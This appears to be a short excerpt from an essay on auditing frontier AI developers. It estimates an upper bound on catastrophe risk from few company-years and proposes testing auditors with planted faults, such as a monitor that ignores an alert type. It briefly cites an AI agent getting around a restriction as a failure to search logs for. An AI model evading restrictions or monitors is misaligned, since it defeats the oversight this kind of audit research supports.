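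Audits of frontier AI developers are the hardest to study because there are so few developers and the worst failures should be extremely rare. Suppose auditors approve all six companies that signed the September accord, and none causes a catastrophe in five years. For those 30 company-years, the same calculation an auditor uses for a clean sample gives a 95 percent upper bound on the risk of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent per company per year. The real risk might be far lower, but 30 company-years are too few to establish that.

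Researchers could learn more from smaller failures, such as an AI agent getting around a restriction, if all the companies searched their logs for them equally hard. Researchers could also test the auditors. A developer could plant 20 faults in a copy of its internal systems, such as a monitor that ignores one kind of alert or a model missing from the inventory, and invite several audit teams to look for them. If one team found 17 and another found six, readers would have good reason to trust a clean report from the first team more.
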